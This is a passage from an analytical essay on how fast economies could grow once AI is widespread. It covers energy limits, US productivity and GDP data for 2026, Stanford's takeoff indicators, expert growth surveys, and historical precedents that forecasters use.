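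Metals matter less, because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring as the best copper ores run out and mining gets harder. Davidson and Hadshar go too far when they argue that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, since humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, as a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out. Britain escaped that limit because it found a substitute for land. Solar power might similarly replace oil, but the solar capacity has to be built first.

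Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Demand isn't much of a problem for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, demand would have to come from new wants, or from governments and companies that expand because their rivals do. If two equal economies could each double in ten months by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years. Such rivalry is plausible, but the tables can't show whether it would happen.

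Permits could delay power stations even if robots could build them in weeks. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doubts that bans would last, because builders would move to another state and countries that refused the robots would fall behind. But rules short of a ban could easily add several years to the first doubling in every large economy at once.

The calculation also depends on automating nearly all the work of making things. Binder argues that a few gaps wouldn't matter at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more people, provided that all displaced workers could learn that task. Among the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep, some, such as caring for patients with dementia, wouldn't hold back a steel mill, but rewiring old buildings could.

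Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence that factories and power stations could copy themselves within a few years if they needed no human workers, but contain no evidence about when or whether they will stop needing them.

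### How long such growth could last

The world's energy supply of just over 600 exajoules a year is a continuous flow of about 19 terawatts, or roughly 20. (A terawatt is a trillion watts.) The sunlight reaching the top of Earth's atmosphere is about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times as much. The time until energy use equals it is

t = ln(8,700) / ln(1 + r)

where r is yearly growth. A nearer limit is the electricity people could get by covering all land with solar panels, which Binder puts at 6,000 terawatts.

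| Energy use grows by | Years to 6,000 terawatts | Years to all sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 250 | 400 |
| 10% a year | 60 | 95 |
| 30% a year | 22 | 35 |
| 100% a year | 8 | 13 |

The physicist Tom Murphy made the 2.3% calculation famous. He explains in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) that he lowered the growth rate from 2.9% because 2.3% conveniently gives a tenfold increase every century. His university, UC San Diego, reports that energy use growing at this rate from 18 terawatts would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's entire output in 1,300. At 30% a year, matching the Sun's output would take about 117 years.

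Errors in the inputs hardly change these dates. If Earth received twice as much sunlight, growth of 30% a year could last less than three years longer. The link between energy and output matters much more. Going by the past ratios, output growth of 30% a year might need energy growth of only 11% to 20% a year, and the economy would then reach the limit in 50 to 86 years.

Waste heat would become a problem sooner if the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels rather than solar panels. If energy use grew 30% a year, the waste heat would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 16 years, enough by itself to warm the planet by more than half a degree. Solar panels add less heat because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

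Even ordinary growth can't continue for very long by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he responds to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Their objection has some force over a century or two, since output has already grown faster than energy use, but it is hard to believe over thousands of years, because each atom would eventually have to support more value than everything people produce today.

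Karnofsky's calculation means that today's growth rate can't continue forever, but it doesn't show whether growth will speed up before it slows down. Energy supply could still grow a lot first, because going from 20 to 6,000 terawatts takes about eight doublings. Hanson counted a similar number of doublings of output in the farming era, which took nearly seven thousand years. An economy that doubled its energy supply every year would go from 20 to 6,000 terawatts in about eight years.

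## The AI economy in 2026, measured and forecast

Official forecasts for world growth in 2026 are far below the rate of an economy that doubles every few years. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects world output to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, down from growth of 3.5% in 2025.

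AI could be adding more to growth than these totals suggest, because an energy shock has been reducing growth at the same time. The IMF's forecast assumes that oil costs nearly 41% more in 2026 than in 2025, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting the damage. But some of the growth came from sources that will run out. The OECD warns that households have been spending their savings, energy stocks are low, and government support has strained public finances.

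### American growth and the building boom

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but single quarters are very noisy. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

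Investment contributed a good deal to growth in the latest quarter, and Brown attributes the upward revision partly to software and the construction of AI infrastructure. This growth is weak evidence of whether AI works, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it.

The boost also lasts only as long as investment keeps rising. If companies increase their spending on AI equipment from 2% of GDP to 3% within a year, they add about one percentage point to that year's growth. If they keep spending 3%, they add nothing to growth the next year, and if they go back to 2%, they subtract about a point. Imports reduce the effect. If $60 of every $100 of equipment comes from abroad, only $40 counts towards American output. The IMF reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other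 AI equipment. Its forecast assumes that the boom will moderate.

### Productivity and the information sector

If AI is making workers more productive, output per hour should rise. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

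AI may not be responsible for most of the recent growth in US productivity. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of that growth to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. A firm that runs its machines harder gets more from each hour of work without new technology, but only until the machines reach full capacity.

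The best sign of an AI effect is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector's growth was already unusually fast, averaging 7.68% a year since 2010, compared with 1.22% in the whole economy.

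The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but may have produced over 40% of the national increase in productivity. The data behind the chart imply that each of its workers produced about $585,000 a year in early 2024, four times the national average of $143,000. That makes the sector about 7% of output after adjusting for inflation, and multiplying this share by its 13.7% growth gives nearly one percentage point of national growth. National productivity growth was 0.95 points above its average, and the sector's growth above its own average explains about 0.4 points of that.

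These are rough upper estimates. The sector's share is probably lower at current prices, and the sum doesn't account for workers moving between industries. One good year also isn't enough to establish a new trend.

### Stanford's takeoff indicators

A research group at Stanford looks for early signs more systematically. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether automation was about to cause a rapid acceleration in growth, which he called an economic singularity. He concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests and adds others, for twelve indicators in all. These were its ratings in June 2026:

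| Evidence for takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and primary energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how much of a product's price pays for machines |
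| Contradictory | None |

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020. It then simulates the values it would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. A value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild.

An indicator that was already rising before 2020 can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. But both indicators rated strong were already rising before 2020, so their ratings can't separate the effect of recent AI from whatever was raising capital's share before. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would give about 2.4 of the twelve indicators a mild or strong rating. Five received one, though three of those concern software and computing equipment and probably move together.

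Binder calculated how fast factories could copy themselves, but two of the neutral indicators show no sign yet of such a self-copying economy. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital instead of labor, counting the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make the product and all its inputs without paid human work. For electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier in the century.

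Interest rates are a test of whether people expect to be much richer soon. Those who do have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer them higher rates. Real interest rates were fairly high but still within their historical range. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

### Whether ordinary totals count against a step change

British cotton grew by 7% a year for decades while the national growth rate barely moved. AI could be in a similar position now. Suppose AI services make up 1% of the economy and grow by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The outcome depends on whether their price keeps pace with other prices or falls by 25% a year relative to them:

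| Years from the start | Share, steady price | National growth | Share, falling price | National growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 32% | 17.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Both economies grow by 2.5% in the first year, about as fast as the American economy in 2026. An economy in which AI never has much effect could grow at the same rate that year, so ordinary growth today is almost no evidence about which of the three will happen. It is evidence that explosive growth has not already begun, and each further year of ordinary growth will rule out more of the faster paths.

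How long the totals can hide a change depends on its size. Suppose quarterly growth rates vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ. The number of quarters needed to notice a lasting rise of Δ is roughly

n = (2σ / Δ)²

The figures for the five American quarters above have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, and Goldman Sachs has forecast 1.5 points.

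| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Time needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100 years |
| 0.6 points | 11 years |
| 1.5 points | 2 years |
| 4 points or more | one quarter |

The formula assumes that quarters are independent and that the old average is known, and a recession or a large revision could delay detection further. Still, it would take at least a decade of GDP data to confirm the OECD's forecast, while a move to 30% growth would be obvious almost at once. GDP data might not reveal a step change in its early years, but they would once it was well under way.

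OECD figures on AI use suggest that any such change is still at an early stage. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day and most firms that have adopted AI have not yet reorganized their work around it.

### Signs that could come before GDP

Output is also a late signal because it measures what people have done with a technology, and AI could matter a great deal before people have done much with it. A government might keep its best systems for itself instead of selling access. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth it to an army or a political party but too expensive to replace clerks. Or AI might change who holds power faster than companies can build factories.

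Europe's rise is a partial precedent. By 1700 European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output was still growing very slowly. Anyone who waited for world output to accelerate would have noticed Europe's rise long after much of the conquest was over.

But national figures had already started to change. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. An observer watching the leading country would have seen the change much earlier than one watching the world. The argument also doesn't establish that GDP must change last, since AI might raise output for years before it shifts political or military power.

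Energy use could be a somewhat earlier signal. A data centre draws electricity as soon as it starts running, even if its customers take years to learn how to profit from it. Total primary energy is too broad a measure to show this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that its growth was close to the historical average, while growth in electricity generation was slightly above average. Worldwide, electricity use also grew faster than total energy supply in 2025.

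Even total electricity would react slowly. Suppose data centres use 2% of the world's electricity and their use grows by 20% a year, while all other use grows by 2.5%. Total growth would rise from just under 3% to only about 3.3% in five years, although data centres' own use would be two and a half times as high. Their consumption is therefore a much more sensitive measure than the total. Orders for turbines, transformers and grid connections should move earlier still, because companies have to place them before a site can run. (The Stanford tracker covers the electricity that power stations generate, but not how much capacity people are building.)

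Energy figures have the same weakness as investment figures, because they measure what companies put into AI rather than what they get out. A speculative boom would also raise electricity use, and more efficient chips could let AI do far more work without using much more power. A rise in electricity use would be most convincing as evidence of AI-driven growth if productivity also grew faster outside the industries that build and run AI.

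### What economists expected in early 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of expert opinion. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, it asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents first gave odds on how capable AI would be by 2030. They then forecast growth, both based on their own expectations and assuming that AI advances rapidly.

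The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long term, so these respondents expected AI to add only about half a percentage point.

Economists expected AI to keep improving. They gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and can run a research laboratory with some supervision. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

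Even with rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% to 55%, which by itself would lower growth by about half a percentage point a year. Reaching 3.5% despite that decline would require output per worker to grow faster than if the share held steady.

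This is a surprisingly small effect for robots that can do nearly all industrial work. Some economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and factories. These are good reasons to expect delay in the 2030s, but they explain much less about 2050, when companies would have had twenty years to build whatever they needed. Lasting limits would have to come from something else, such as laws, scarce materials or tasks that people insist on having humans do.

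### The past cases behind the forecasts

Other forecasts cover a far wider range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. In scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek, growth reaches 18% a year, more than 200 times Acemoglu's yearly figure. The article gives the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

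Much of the range corresponds to different past cases. Applying several of them to an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% gives these results:

| Past case | What happened to growth | Growth if AI did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Computer boom of the late 1990s | Productivity growth rose by 0.6 points | 2.6% |
| The United States, 1992–2001 | Growth averaged about 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Britain, 1700–60 to 1830–56 | Growth rose 3.5-fold | 7% |
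| The world, ancient times to the nineteenth century | Growth rose 9- to 26-fold | 18–52% |

The economists' overall forecast is close to the computer boom. Their forecast for rapid progress matches the 1990s as a whole, and the top of their range matches British industrialisation. Korinek's 18% is where the step in the world economy begins. The matches are partly coincidence, and Korinek gets his number from a model, not a historical ratio. But they show that a forecaster can easily arrive at 3% or 20%, depending on which precedent they choose.

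Goldman Sachs treats AI as a "general-purpose technology" like electricity or the combustion engine, one that spreads to most industries and makes other inventions more useful. Electrification took about 40 years and computerization about 20. OECD economists use similar precedents but expect more resistance from licensing, liability law and slow institutions. For example, AI that reads medical scans well still needs approval from regulators, payment from insurers, and a rule about who pays when it misses a tumor.

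Growth settled at a much higher rate after the Industrial Revolution than before it, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it groups the Industrial Revolution with electricity and computers as technologies that made people richer once, after which growth "settled". Electricity and computers fit that description better, since growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year for about a century. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether AI will affect growth as electricity and computers did or as industrialisation did.

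### Abilities or effects

Forecasters could also disagree because some expect much more capable AI than others. The survey allows a rough comparison of the two sources of disagreement. Here the left column uses the economists' medians. The right column uses Korinek's top figure for rapid progress, and assumes that he and the economists would agree if progress were slower:

| | Economists' view of AI's effects | Korinek's highest scenario |
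|---|---|---|
| AI progress as economists expect | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 18% |

An economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their forecast by one point, out of a gap of 15.5. The other 14.5 points come from what they think such AI would do to the economy. For someone who already shares Korinek's view of those effects, the whole gap depends on how capable AI becomes. The gap therefore can't be split into fixed shares for the two beliefs, because each changes the forecast more when the other is also held.

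The Forecasting Research Institute analyzed the variation in the experts' growth forecasts and found that it came mainly from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would progress. AI's progress since the survey may therefore change their forecasts very little. If the economists now gave rapid progress a 50% chance instead of 14%, their own numbers would imply only about 0.4 percentage points more growth.

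Acemoglu and Korinek disagree more about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is simple to check, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He thinks AI will affect only about 5% of output over the decade, and that displaced workers will move into the hard tasks. Korinek thinks tasks get gradually harder, with no sharp divide between easy and hard, and that AI will keep learning to do harder ones.

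Wages are one way to test this. If copywriters' pay falls but that of nurses, teachers and electricians does not, Acemoglu's division still holds. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is probably starting to do the harder work too. A change in the growth rate would take longer to detect. Research output would have to start rising with the computing that laboratories buy instead of the number of scientists they employ, and this may not appear in new drugs and patents until years after it happens.
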